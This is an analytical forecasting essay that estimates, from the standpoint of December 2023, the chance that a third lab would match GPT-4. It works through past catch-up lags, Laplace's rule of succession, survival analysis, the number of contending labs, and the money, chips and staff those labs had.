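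Measuring by exam scores would give a shorter lag. Inflection reported in June 2023 that the model behind its chatbot, Pi, had beaten GPT-3.5 on MMLU, less than seven months after ChatGPT's release. The starting date is also debatable, because OpenAI had been selling earlier models of the GPT-3.5 series since the spring of 2022. Counting from then adds about eight months to every figure. The ChatGPT date is better for a comparison with GPT-4, since most rivals learned then what they had to compete with, but it makes the followers look faster.

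No third lab had matched GPT-4 by 31 December 2023. Claude 1, the closest third-lab model on Chatbot Arena, was still behind, so the correct entry for GPT-4 is "more than 9½ months".

| Leading model | Public from | First match by a third lab | Third organisation at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 14½ months (AI21 Labs) | 16½ months (Microsoft and Nvidia, not on general sale) |
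| GPT-3.5, as ChatGPT | November 2022 | 3½ months (Anthropic) | about 12 months (Mistral) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | more than 9½ months | more than 9½ months |

For the fixed threshold, the column on the first third lab is the closer analogy, since a contender can match GPT-4 without waiting for Google to do so. The last column is the more cautious choice because it depends less on one exceptional lab. Anthropic's 3½ months is a doubtful guide to what other labs could do, since its founders included several people who had built GPT-3.

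Three leads, one of them with no end date, are a very small sample. They are also less independent than they look, because the same company held all three and some of the same people were trying to catch up.

### Claims of parity in 2023

Several developers would have disputed that empty entry for GPT-4. On 17 October 2023 Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, presented Ernie 4.0 and said it was not inferior to GPT-4 in any respect. The GPT-4 entry matters more than any other in the record because, if Li was right, a third lab had matched GPT-4 after seven months and rule (a) was already met before the forecast began.

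Ernie 4.0 meets part of rule (a) because the public could use it, at least in China, once Baidu began selling access in November. But the rule also requires a score at least as high as GPT-4's on the same measure, and Chatbot Arena had no rating for Ernie 4.0. Forecasters had only Baidu's word and demonstrations Baidu had chosen, so the right entry is "unconfirmed" rather than "no". A forecaster who thought there was a 10% chance that Li was right should have carried that 10% into the estimate for rule (a).

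The GPT-3 record has one discouraging example of relying on a developer's word. Meta called OPT-175B comparable to GPT-3, and a careful outsider more or less accepted this but changed his mind within a year. Baidu's case was weaker, since Meta had at least published scores on shared benchmarks and let researchers examine the model.

Cottier judged that Baidu's earlier model, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, probably equaled GPT-3, based on little more than its training computation. Accepting that evidence for 2021 while requiring independent scores for 2023 seems inconsistent. It is better to require independent scores in both years and mark the earlier Chinese models as unconfirmed too. This doesn't change the lags, because AI21 Labs and the Microsoft partnership had announced their models before ERNIE 3.0 Titan came out.

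Other claims fail for simpler reasons. In August 2023 Phind, a start-up that made a search engine for programmers, announced that it had beaten GPT-4 with a modified version of one of Meta's models. The model scored 69.5% on one test of short Python programs, above the 67.0% OpenAI had published for GPT-4. But it was specialized for programming, and nobody suggested that it matched GPT-4 at law or chemistry. In November, Inflection called its new model, Inflection-2, the second most capable in the world, conceding that GPT-4 was better.

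### What is missing from the record

Every row in the GPT-3 table depends on something somebody published. Cottier warned users of his database that it was incomplete and that most of its cells would stay empty. The gaps are not random, and they bias the estimate in different directions.

Failed attempts are the hardest to find, because a company that spent several million dollars on a disappointing model would have good reason not to disclose it. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 and stopped at 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. We know about this failure only because EleutherAI worked in the open and released what it had. When Cottier asked Connor Leahy, one of its founders, about other attempts, he learned of two more, a Russian model with 13 billion parameters and a Japanese one with about 7 billion, neither of which came close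 to GPT-3.

This matters a great deal to a forecaster who wants the chance that a particular contender, such as xAI, will succeed, because the obvious method is to divide successes by attempts. Cottier knew of two projects that explicitly aimed to replicate GPT-3, Meta's and EleutherAI's, and he counted Meta's as a success, which gives one in two. His later note on OPT lowers that to zero in two, and Leahy's additions make it zero in four. Since an unknown number of other failures went unreported, no success rate per lab is very reliable. This matters very little for the question here, which is whether *any* third lab will succeed, because the forecaster then needs the date of the first success, and failures elsewhere don't change that date.

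Unpublished successes cause the opposite error. DeepMind had a model better than GPT-3 about ten months before Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, the first such model in the public record. Anthropic disclosed in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and had kept it for safety research. Its lag of 3½ months is therefore partly due to when it chose to launch a product. A forecaster in December 2023 had to allow for the possibility that some lab was already testing a model as good as GPT-4. Under the four rules, such a model doesn't count until the public can use it, so the recorded lags are the right ones to use, but a lab could release a hidden model very quickly.

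Lags that are still running when the record closes are easy to leave out because they have no final length to enter. The two completed lags to a third lab, 14½ and 3½ months, average nine months. GPT-4 had already gone longer than that without a match, so including it would raise the average even if a match came the next day. If the match took another year, the average would be just over 13 months. Methods for handling unfinished lags belong with the probability calculation, but they only work if the forecaster has recorded those lags.

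The choice of which leading models to study is another source of selection bias. People study GPT-3 because it was a surprise. Cottier estimated that it arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a range of five to 17 months. A model that far ahead of its time should take longer than usual to match, so a record of famous leads will tend to overstate the normal lag. GPT-4 was also a famous lead, so this bias matters less here than it would in a forecast about a routine release.

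A lead can also last because nobody is trying to match it. In Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, a later catalog of systems trained with more than 10²³ operations, the first two entries are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing programs, published in 2017. The catalog lists no later game-playing system, and its next model of any kind dates from 2020. A forecaster who defined the reference class by computing power alone would have to record a lead of more than six years. That would reveal little about how hard AlphaGo was to match, because the big labs had moved on to language. By contrast, at least half a dozen well-funded companies were openly trying to match GPT-4 in 2023.

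### A wider class: putting a satellite into orbit

Satellite launches are a useful comparison because there are so few language models to go on, and launches also need a lot of money and scarce expertise. Each launch is a clear event with a certain date, and the failures were mostly public.

The Soviet Union put Sputnik 1 into orbit on 4 October 1957. The United States followed with Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, less than four months later. The third country to launch a satellite on its own rocket was France, on 26 November 1965, more than eight years after Sputnik 1.

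The case raises the same problems of definition as the language models. Canada had a satellite in orbit in 1962, but an American rocket carried it there, so Canada was third only if the rule counts satellites rather than launchers. The French satellite weighed about 40 kilograms, half as much as Sputnik. France had met the fixed threshold of reaching orbit but was far from meeting a moving one, because both leaders had by then sent people into space.

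If AI had followed the same timeline after GPT-4 as satellites did after Sputnik, a third lab would have caught up in the spring of 2031. Very few people in the field would have believed that in December 2023, and they had good reasons. A start-up could rent the chips it needed and read much of the method in published papers. Nobody could rent a rocket factory in 1958, and rocket engineering overlapped with that of nuclear missiles. AI also had far more contenders, and customers were waiting to pay whichever of them succeeded.

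The language-model record should therefore get most of the weight, even though it includes only three leaders. The satellite case is mainly useful for showing that a third entrant can be slow even when the second was quick. Without it, a forecaster who had seen only lags of 3½ and 14½ months might have treated anything beyond two years as impossible.

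## Turning the record into a probability

The record contains two completed lags, one unfinished lag and a list of labs that were trying to catch up. Four simple methods turn it into a probability. Two use only how long GPT-4 had gone unmatched, one uses the lags behind earlier models, and one counts the contenders. They give different probabilities, mostly because the record is so short that the forecaster has to add assumptions.

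All the calculations use what a forecaster knew on 31 December 2023. *T* is the time from GPT-4's release to that date, 292 days or 9.6 months. *t* is the number of months ahead, 12 for the end of 2024 and 24 for the end of 2025. A match means reaching a fixed threshold, the performance of GPT-4 as OpenAI released it. Baidu's unconfirmed claim for Ernie 4.0 doesn't count.

### The rule of succession

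Dividing the number of matches so far by the number of months gives a chance of zero, but hardly anyone in 2023 thought matching GPT-4 was impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace addressed this problem two centuries ago. He treated the past as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance *p* of success, and assumed that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely.

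A run of *n* failures has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so each failure makes high values of *p* less believable. To get the chance of success on the next trial, Laplace averaged *p* over all its possible values, weighting each by how well it explains the failures:

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. If *s* of the *n* trials had succeeded, the answer would be (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains this as adding two "virtual" trials, one success and one failure, to the real ones. Averaging (1 − *p*)^*m* in the same way after *n* failures gives the chance that the next *m* trials all fail. That chance is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so the chance of at least one success is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

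Laplace could count draws from an urn, but GPT-4's lead didn't come divided into trials. A forecaster could treat each year, quarter, month or day as one, and the choice changes the answer:

| Length of a trial | Failed trials so far | Match by end of 2024 | Match by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.8 | 36% | 53% |
| Quarter | 3.2 | 49% | 66% |
| Month | 9.6 | 53% | 69% |
| Day | 292 | 56% | 71% |

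The formula is meant for whole trials, so using 0.8 of a trial is only an approximation. With whole years only, the chance for 2024 would be 50% if the forecaster ignored the unfinished year and 33% if they counted it as a full failure.

If a trial lasts *d* months, the formula becomes *t*/(*T* + *t* + *d*), so longer trials always lower the chance. This is because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whatever its length. Using yearly trials therefore means assuming that, in March 2023, there was a 50% chance of a match within a year, while using daily trials means assuming the same chance of a match by the next day.

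### The time-invariant version

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show that the rule's estimate depends on how the same record is divided into trials. In their example, two seismologists study a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance of no earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%.

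The repair is to drop trials and work with a rate, *λ*, the average number of events per month. If the rate is constant, the chance of no event in *t* months is e^(−*λt*). The forecaster doesn't know *λ*, so they need a starting distribution for it, and Sevilla and Erdil choose one proportional to 1/*λ* because it is the only one that stays the same whether time is in days or years. After *s* events in a period of length *T*, the weight on each rate is proportional to *λ*^(*s* − 1) × e^(−*λT*). Averaging e^(−*λt*) over those weights gives the chance of no event in the next *t* months:

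(1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*s*)

With *s* = 0 this equals 1, which would mean that an event that has never happened never will. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success. Their recommended formulas are:

| Past events in time *T* | Chance of no event in the next *t* months |
|---|---|
| None | 1/(1 + *t*/*T*) |
| *s* events, in a period fixed beforehand | (1 + *t*/*T*)^(−(*s* + 1)) |
| *s* events, in a period chosen to begin with the first one | (1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*s*) |

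The exponent is lower in the last row because a period that begins with an event always contains at least one, so the first event provides no evidence about the rate.

For GPT-4 there were no past events in 9.6 months, so the chance of a match is 1 − 1/(1 + 12/9.6), or 56%, by the end of 2024 and 1 − 1/(1 + 24/9.6), or 71%, by the end of 2025. Laplace's formula gives the same results as *d* approaches zero, which is why the daily trials gave nearly the same probabilities.

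Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives the same form in another way. He assumes a constant but unknown rate that is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, *K*. The chance of no event in the first *T* months is then (1 − e^(−*KT*))/(*KT*). As *KT* grows, the chance of waiting at least another *t* months approaches 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). Sevilla and Erdil's formula therefore implicitly assumes that very high rates were possible at the start. If the forecaster was sure that matches came no faster than one every ten months on average, so that *K* = 0.1, the chance of a match in 2024 would be 36% instead of 56%.

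The formula also gives a monthly chance of a match of 1/*T*, which shrinks as time passes. It is about 10% at the end of 2023 and falls to under 5% by the end of 2024 if nobody succeeds. Ord stresses that the true rate doesn't have to change for the estimate to fall. The estimate falls because each month without a match is evidence that the true rate was low from the start.

The physicist J. Richard Gott had already used this formula to predict how long Broadway plays, governments and the human species would last. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that the formula is justified only when the forecaster can identify no natural time scale. To make the point, Caves offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of six dogs aged over ten. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living to twice its age, and Caves offered two-to-one odds that it would not. Gott declined,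 saying that he didn't do bets, and also objected that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. Caves would have won all six bets. Language models have natural time scales too. Training a large one takes months, and the earlier lags suggest that a lab needs between a few months and a couple of years to catch up. A forecaster who uses only *T* ignores this information.

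### Correcting for an optimistic start

Critics of Laplace's rule usually complain that it makes unprecedented events too likely. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any mental work as well as a person. If the founders of AI research had used the rule in 1956, they would have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. Counting each month as a trial, rather than each year, would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Even after decades without AGI, the rule still gave Davidson a 20% chance of it by 2036, which fell to 4% when he replaced the 50% chance in the first year with 1 in 300.

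The same problem arises with GPT-4 on a smaller scale. In mid-April 2023, one month after its release, the time-invariant formula would have given a 12/13, or 92%, chance of a match within a year. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the formula when the past period is much shorter than the future one. In December 2023, the past period was slightly shorter than the one-year forecast and less than half as long as the two-year forecast. The two-year estimate of 71% is therefore less reliable than the one-year estimate of 56%.

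Davidson's remedy is to base the starting chance on comparable cases. Suppose a forecaster in March 2023 would have given a match an even chance of arriving within *h* months. With one virtual success, as in Davidson's main estimates, the chance of a match in the next *t* months, after *T* months without one, is *t*/(*T* + *t* + *h*). This is Laplace's formula with *h* taken from the record instead of from an arbitrary trial length. Setting *h* to AI21 Labs' 14½-month lag behind GPT-3 gives a 33% chance of a match by the end of 2024 and 50% by the end of 2025. Anthropic's 3½-month lag behind GPT-3.5 gives 48% and 65%.

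So the complaint is valid for the unadjusted formula, and correcting for it lowers the estimate for 2024 by 8 to 23 percentage points. But it is weaker here than for AGI, because third labs had already caught up with two earlier leading models, while nobody had ever built AGI.

Other starting assumptions also lower the figure. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives a variant, based on work by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, that adds half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. With very short trials, it gives 33% for the end of 2024 and 47% for the end of 2025. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that Laplace treated a success rate between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many real processes rarely succeed.

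*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) recounts Jeffreys's complaint that the low confidence Laplace's rule gives to unbroken regularities "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". He thought a forecaster should set aside some probability for an exceptionless law. For GPT-4 that probability would be tiny, because OpenAI had shown that a company could build such a model, and it would be odd if no other company ever did.

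### Waiting times from past lags

A forecaster can also start from how long earlier matches took. If the average wait is *μ* months and the chance of a match is the same in every month, the rate is 1/*μ* and the chance of a match within *t* months is:

1 − e^(−*t*/*μ*)

These are the results for five average waits that the record could support:

| Average wait | Where it comes from | Match by end of 2024 | Match by end of 2025 |
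|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | The two completed lags to a third lab | 74% | 93% |
| 12 months | Third organisation to reach GPT-3.5's level | 63% | 86% |
| 13.8 months | The two completed lags, with GPT-4's unfinished one | 58% | 82% |
| 23 months | Meta's OPT-175B after GPT-3 | 41% | 65% |
| 33 months | Meta's LLaMA after GPT-3 | 30% | 52% |

A forecaster in 2023 would most likely have used either the 12-month or the 23-month figure, and the choice between them changes the estimated probability for 2024 by 22 percentage points. Which past event to count matters at least as much as which formula to use.

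If the chance of a match stays constant over time, the 9.6 months that had already passed since GPT-4's release make no difference. Building a model takes time, but not a fixed amount of it, so it would be wrong to treat the lag as a timetable and add it to GPT-4's release date. A lag of 12 months would then put the match in mid-March 2024, making the chance by the end of 2024 100% instead of 63%, and a lag of 23 months would put it in mid-February 2025, making the chance 0% instead of 41%.

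A lab has to raise money, get chips, train the model for months and then test it. A lab that started from nothing when GPT-4 appeared had almost no chance of matching it the following month, but its chance could become very good as its training run neared completion. By December 2023 the contenders had been able to respond for more than nine months, and some were partway through building their next models, so the monthly chance was probably higher than in April and still rising.

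Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this changing chance the hazard. Ord describes a common way of letting it vary, the Weibull distribution, which has one extra number, *k*. The hazard is constant when *k* is 1, falls over time when *k* is below 1 and rises when *k* is above 1. These are the chances of a match by the end of 2024, given that none had come in the first 9.6 months:

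| Hazard | Average wait of 12 months | Average wait of 23 months |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (*k* = ½) | 47% | 37% |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 63% | 41% |
| Rising in proportion to time (*k* = 2) | 87% | 43% |

A hazard that rises over time changes the probability a lot if matches usually take a year, because a match would then be nearly due, but changes it little if they usually take two.

The chance may also fall over time, because every month without a match suggests that GPT-4 was harder to copy than people thought. Ord's *The Lindy Effect* covers a case where both reasons apply, in which the hazard rises as a power of time but the forecaster doesn't know how high it is. If the hazard rises in proportion to time, the chance of no match becomes (1 + *t*/*T*)^(−2), and the 56% chance of a match in 2024 becomes 80%.

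### Lags that are still running

GPT-4's lag was unfinished, so the forecaster knew only that it was longer than 9.6 months. Survival analysis can use that partial knowledge. A completed lag of *x* months contributes *λ*e^(−*λx*) to the likelihood, the probability density of a match at *x* months, while an unfinished lag contributes e^(−*λx*), the probability of no match by then.

Sevilla and Erdil do this for large earthquakes in Chile, with completed gaps of four years and one year and an unfinished gap of seven years. They get a 62% chance of another within seven and a half years. The formula in their table would give 77%, because it adds a virtual success that the worked example leaves out. The virtual success makes this much difference because there are so few events.

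For the matches by a third lab, the calculation is:

*λ*e^(−14.5*λ*) × *λ*e^(−3.5*λ*) × e^(−9.6*λ*) = *λ*² × e^(−27.6*λ*)

The record contains two matches in 27.6 months of waiting. With the starting distribution 1/*λ*, the chance of no match in the next *t* months is (27.6/(27.6 + *t*))², so the chance of a match is 51% by the end of 2024 and 71% by the end of 2025. Dropping the unfinished lag would raise the 2024 figure to 64%, and adding a virtual success would raise it to 66%. Using the more cautious lags to the third organisation, 16½ and 12 months, lowers the chance to 42% by the end of 2024 and 62% by the end of 2025.

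All of these figures still assume a constant rate. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool in medical trials, estimates the rate from the data without assuming how it changes over time, but it works badly with only three lags. The only recorded lag longer than 9.6 months is 14½ months, so the method puts the probability of a match at zero before late May 2024 and at 100% by then. A record this short can't give a useful estimate unless we assume some pattern for the rate, even a doubtful one.

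### Counting the contenders

The last method starts from each lab's chance of success. Suppose five contenders (Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Inflection) each had a 20% chance of matching GPT-4 in 2024. If their chances are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 20%.

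The 20% is a guess, because failed attempts are too poorly documented to give a success rate per lab. If the five labs' outcomes were independent, a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance of at least one success, and 30% each would give 83%. The result depends about as much on this guess as on how closely the labs' outcomes are linked. The real labs also weren't equally strong. If one favorite had a 60% chance and the other four had 10% each, the chance of at least one success would be 74% if their outcomes were independent. It would be at least 60% however closely their outcomes were linked, because the favorite's success would be enough.

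Several things linked the contenders. Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities found that the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was getting enough computing power, followed by finding people with the right experience. Most contenders bought chips from the same supplier, Nvidia, so a shortage or a better chip would affect them all. Cottier estimated that the final training run of Meta's OPT-175B cost about $1.7 million, against $12 million for GPT-3. Part of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips that were up to six times as efficient.

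Know-how spread in the same way. The developers of all nine models Cottier studied had published their designs and training settings. He estimated that having all the settings would save someone copying GPT-3 about 8% of the computing cost, and that EleutherAI had saved about a month by reusing them. He called the wider process a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of datasets, software and methods leads to the spread of models. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's design or training settings, which held back every contender at once. If one contender worked out the missing details and published them, all the others would benefit.

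Publicity also influenced all the contenders. According to Cottier, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers and the chips, and mainly lacked the realization that models like GPT-3 were so useful. By the end of 2023, ChatGPT had made this obvious to everyone, which removed that cause of delay and gave every contender a reason to hurry.

Other influences were particular to one lab, such as a failed training run, a good hire or a decision to delay a release. The answer therefore lies between 20% and 67%, and a simple model gives a rough estimate. Suppose there is an even chance that 2024 is a good year for catching up, and that each lab has a 35% chance of success in a good year and a 5% chance in a bad one. The average is still 20% per lab, but the chance of at least one success is 56%. If each lab instead has a 40% chance in a good year and none in a bad one, the chance of at least one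 success falls to 46%.

The chance of a match could be higher than it would be if the labs' results were independent, because the contenders were competing for the same chips and researchers. One lab's bad luck could help another, which makes it less likely that they all fail. If it were certain that exactly one of the five would succeed, each could have a 20% chance while the chance of a match was 100%. That extreme is hard to believe for 2024, and the shared obstacles were probably stronger than the competition.

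The links also limit how much we can infer from the failures of 2023. Sempere (2023), in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, collected 206 unsolved mathematical conjectures to test whether the rule would correctly predict how many of them would be solved. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that the conjectures' outcomes were linked, so the test was closer to a single draw than to 206 separate ones. Likewise, five labs failing to match GPT-4 in the same nine months is much weaker evidence than five independent failures, and little stronger than one failure if all five were waiting for the same chips.

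### Which rule the numbers answer

Here are the main results together:

| Method | By end of 2024 | By end of 2025 | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession, with trials of a year to a day | 36% to 56% | 53% to 71% | (a) |
| Time-invariant rule | 56% | 71% | (a) |
| The same, starting from a typical lag of 3½ or 14½ months | 48% or 33% | 65% or 50% | (a) |
| Constant monthly chance, average wait of 12 or 23 months | 63% or 41% | 86% or 65% | Roughly (a) |
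| Both completed lags and the unfinished one | 51% | 71% | (a) |
| Five contenders at 20% a year each | 20% to 67% | 36% to 89% | Whichever kind of match the 20% describes |

Under rule (a), a third lab must match GPT-4 by the end of 2024. Estimates of the probability range from 20% to 67%, and most fall between 35% and 65%, so 50% is a reasonable starting figure. The average waits were 12 months for a third organisation to catch up and 23 months for an openly released model to do so. These fit the rule only loosely because both events tend to come later than the first match by any third lab.

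The 2025 column gives an upper limit of roughly 70% for rule (d), because a lab that is level with the leaders on 31 December 2025 has also matched GPT-4 by then. It doesn't directly give a probability for any of the four rules, since none of them uses the fixed threshold at the end of 2025. Rules (b) and (c) can't be likelier than rule (a), so their upper limit is about 50%.

It is much harder to say how far below the ceiling they should be. Every lag in the record measures the time until somebody reached a level that a leader had already set. It leaves out the leader's progress in the meantime, which can change whether a lab has caught up. For example, Anthropic's match with GPT-3.5 counts as a lag of 3½ months, but OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day as Claude 1, so under a moving threshold Anthropic was immediately behind again.

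A closing date adds a further condition, because the third lab must still be level on that particular day. Let *a* be the monthly rate at which a third lab draws level with the leaders, and *b* the monthly rate at which it falls behind again. If both rates are constant and every third lab starts out behind, the chance that one is level after *t* months is:

*a*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*))

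Suppose that, on average, drawing level takes a year (*a* = 1/12) and parity then lasts four months (*b* = 1/4). The chance of being level at least once in 2024, as rule (b) requires, is 63%. The chance of being level on the last day of 2024, as rule (c) requires, is about 25%, and it is also about 25% for the last day of 2025. If parity lasted a year, the chances for those two dates would be 43% and 49%.

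These values of *a* and *b* are only examples. We can't estimate *b* from the record because it includes no measured periods of parity, and *a* isn't the same as the rate of reaching a fixed level, since a leader that keeps improving is harder to catch. A forecaster at the end of 2023 could therefore calculate a rough figure for rule (a), but had to rely on judgment for the other three rules.

### Whether so few cases support any number

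Some readers will think that two completed lags are no basis for a probability. When Epoch AI's *Grokking* guide to Davidson's method appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter made a similar objection. The commenter denied that research has a clear-cut first trial with a sensible probability, and called the starting assumption "useless".

Two matches in 27.6 months of waiting is thin evidence. With the starting distribution 1/*λ*, it leaves a 90% probability that the true average wait is between about six months and six and a half years. The chance of a match in 2024 is 86% if the average wait is six months and 14% if it is six and a half years. The estimate of 51% is an average over all the possible rates, so a forecaster can give it without knowing which rate is right.

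A business deciding at the end of 2023 whether to sign a two-year contract with OpenAI had to assume something about how soon there would be an alternative. Declining to give a number would only have hidden that assumption. Even a range of 14% to 86% rules out the positions people argue for most loudly, that a match is certain or that OpenAI can't be caught. Unlike "too early to tell", a number can also be scored against the outcome.

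Davidson had worse data, since no one had built AGI. He used each of several reference classes that he considered weak, such as ambitious technologies that scientists were openly trying to build, to set rough limits on the starting chance. He estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 but considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible. The equivalent estimate for the GPT-4 question would be 50%, with anything from 35% to 65% easy to defend. An estimate based on so little evidence should change a lot when better evidence arrives, and in December 2023 there was already some about the contenders' money, chips and staff.

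## Adjusting for money, computing power, people and know-how

The time-invariant rule gave a 56% chance that a third lab would match GPT-4 by the end of 2024. This estimate was based only on the fact that nobody had done so in 9.6 months, so it would have been the same whatever resources and expertise the contenders had. One contender was installing 22,000 of the best AI chips, and former OpenAI staff had founded another. A forecaster needs a way to adjust the 56% for facts like these without replacing it.

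### Odds and likelihood ratios

The usual method is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 56% (55.6% before rounding) becomes 1.25, or 5 to 4. Each piece of evidence then gets a likelihood ratio:

chance of seeing the evidence if a third lab will match GPT-4 in 2024 ÷ chance of seeing it if none will

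Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds, and odds ÷ (1 + odds) converts them back into a probability. A ratio of 2 raises the odds from 1.25 to 2.5, which is a probability of 71%. The same ratio would raise a 10% chance only to 18%, so the base rate still matters after the update.

People tend to forget the second half of the ratio, which is how likely the evidence would be if the lab failed. Start-ups announce ambitious plans whether or not they go on to succeed, so an announcement alone justifies a ratio barely above 1.

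A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. The 56% is already based on the nine months without a match, so those months can't count against the contenders again. Anthropic's quick match with GPT-3.5 can count, but only because the time-invariant rule ignores earlier lags. A forecaster who started from the 51%, which is calculated from past lags, would already have used that match.

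Pieces of evidence can also overlap. Inflection raised money, said it would spend most of it on chips, and planned to train its models on those chips. If the money, the chips and the plans each seem to justify a ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios gives 8 for what is largely one fact. The forecaster should ask how surprising each new item is, given everything already counted.

### What made GPT-4 hard to match

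In 2023, the best published estimate of GPT-4's cost was *The Economist*'s figure of more than $100 million. Vipra and Korinek (2023) cited it that September in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. Later estimates depend on the accounting method. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) counted only the value that chips lost while training each model. By their formula, using a $10,000 chip for three months of training costs the project about $800. After adding electricity, they estimated $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra.

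Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* put the computing costs at $78 million and $191 million, based on what cloud companies charge to rent chips. Rental prices overstate the cost for a company that owns its hardware. Google also designs its own chips, which is probably why the two estimates for Gemini Ultra are so far apart.

A newcomer that wants its own chips needs much more money at the start. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. They put staff at 29% to 49% of total development costs for the four models they studied in detail. The number of people credited rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4. The cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. That growth raises the cost of reaching a moving threshold every year, but doesn't affect the cost of matching the GPT-4 of March 2023.

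A contender could rent chips instead, provided that suppliers had enough available. Vipra and Korinek wrote that cloud servers were in short supply and that contracts tied the big suppliers to particular labs, such as Microsoft's exclusive deal with OpenAI. Experienced engineers were scarce too. Learning to build such models takes years, so a new lab had to hire some experienced engineers from the leaders, presumably at higher salaries. OpenAI and Google had also stopped publishing the size and design of their best models.

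Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. Training a model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs very little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. But they thought computing costs at the level models had already reached were "not high enough to deter entry for long", and that the serious barrier was to building larger models. They expected a few companies at the frontier and intense competition just behind it. Cost would then be a mild obstacle to a third lab matching GPT-4 but a severe one to its keeping up with OpenAI and Google.

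Cottier's earlier study suggests that secrecy slowed the groups trying to match GPT-3 less than shortages of chips and experienced staff did, at least for rich labs. His rough guess was that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI's volunteers would have finished their model two months sooner and Meta would have finished OPT-175B two weeks sooner. Secrecy probably caused longer delays for groups trying to match GPT-4, because OpenAI described GPT-3's design in a paper but did not disclose GPT-4's.

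### What made it easier

Investment in generative AI, the field that includes language models, rose nearly ninefold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, as Tech Brew (2024) reported from the Stanford index. The full-year total came out only in April 2024, but many of the large deals were public by December 2023. Not all of this money could go toward catching up with GPT-4, because the category includes many companies that weren't trying to build frontier models. Still, the total was about 250 times *The Economist*'s figure for GPT-4, so a lack of capital was unlikely to stop every contender.

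Matching a given level of capability also gets cheaper over time. Cottier estimated that by late 2022, a lab with its own chips could train a model as good as GPT-3 for about $0.3 million, compared with $12 million for the original. Part of the fall came from newer chips, and the rest from a DeepMind paper of March 2022, which showed how to get the same performance from a smaller model trained on more text. Cottier calculated that this method cut the computation needed for a GPT-3 equivalent to about a third. OpenAI may have already used it for GPT-4, so labs trying to match GPT-4 couldn't count on another similar reduction. They could still expect better chips, and several were already switching to Nvidia's new H100.

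Experienced people were also moving between labs. Anthropic's founders included people who had built GPT-3, and Inflection AI advertised a team drawn from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. They could bring know-how that their former employers no longer published, but probably not the details of later work. The Anthropic group, for example, left OpenAI well before GPT-4.

In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a senior Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage, and that open-source developers would catch up cheaply. One example was Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers made by training a Meta model on ChatGPT's answers, a practice called distillation. Vipra and Korinek cited later research that found such imitations could resemble ChatGPT on ordinary questions but lacked its breadth and depth.

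For this forecast, the memo should get a likelihood ratio of about 1. At a company of Google's size, someone would probably have written it whether or not a third lab was about to succeed. It was also mainly about volunteers and small models, while the most likely challengers to GPT-4 had hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The contenders in December 2023

**Anthropic** had ambitious plans and the best-rated models outside OpenAI. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarized fundraising documents that TechCrunch had obtained that spring. Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years and spend $1 billion on a model called "Claude-Next". It planned to build the model within 18 months, using about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and tens of thousands of chips. That schedule ended around October 2024, well before the closing date.

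By then Anthropic had raised about $700 million in its first two large funding rounds. In September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, starting with $1.25 billion. Anthropic also told potential investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Saying so could help it raise money, but if it believed this, it also had a clear reason to hurry. But users had rated Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 below Claude 1. A 45% chance of Anthropic matching GPT-4 in 2024 seems fair.

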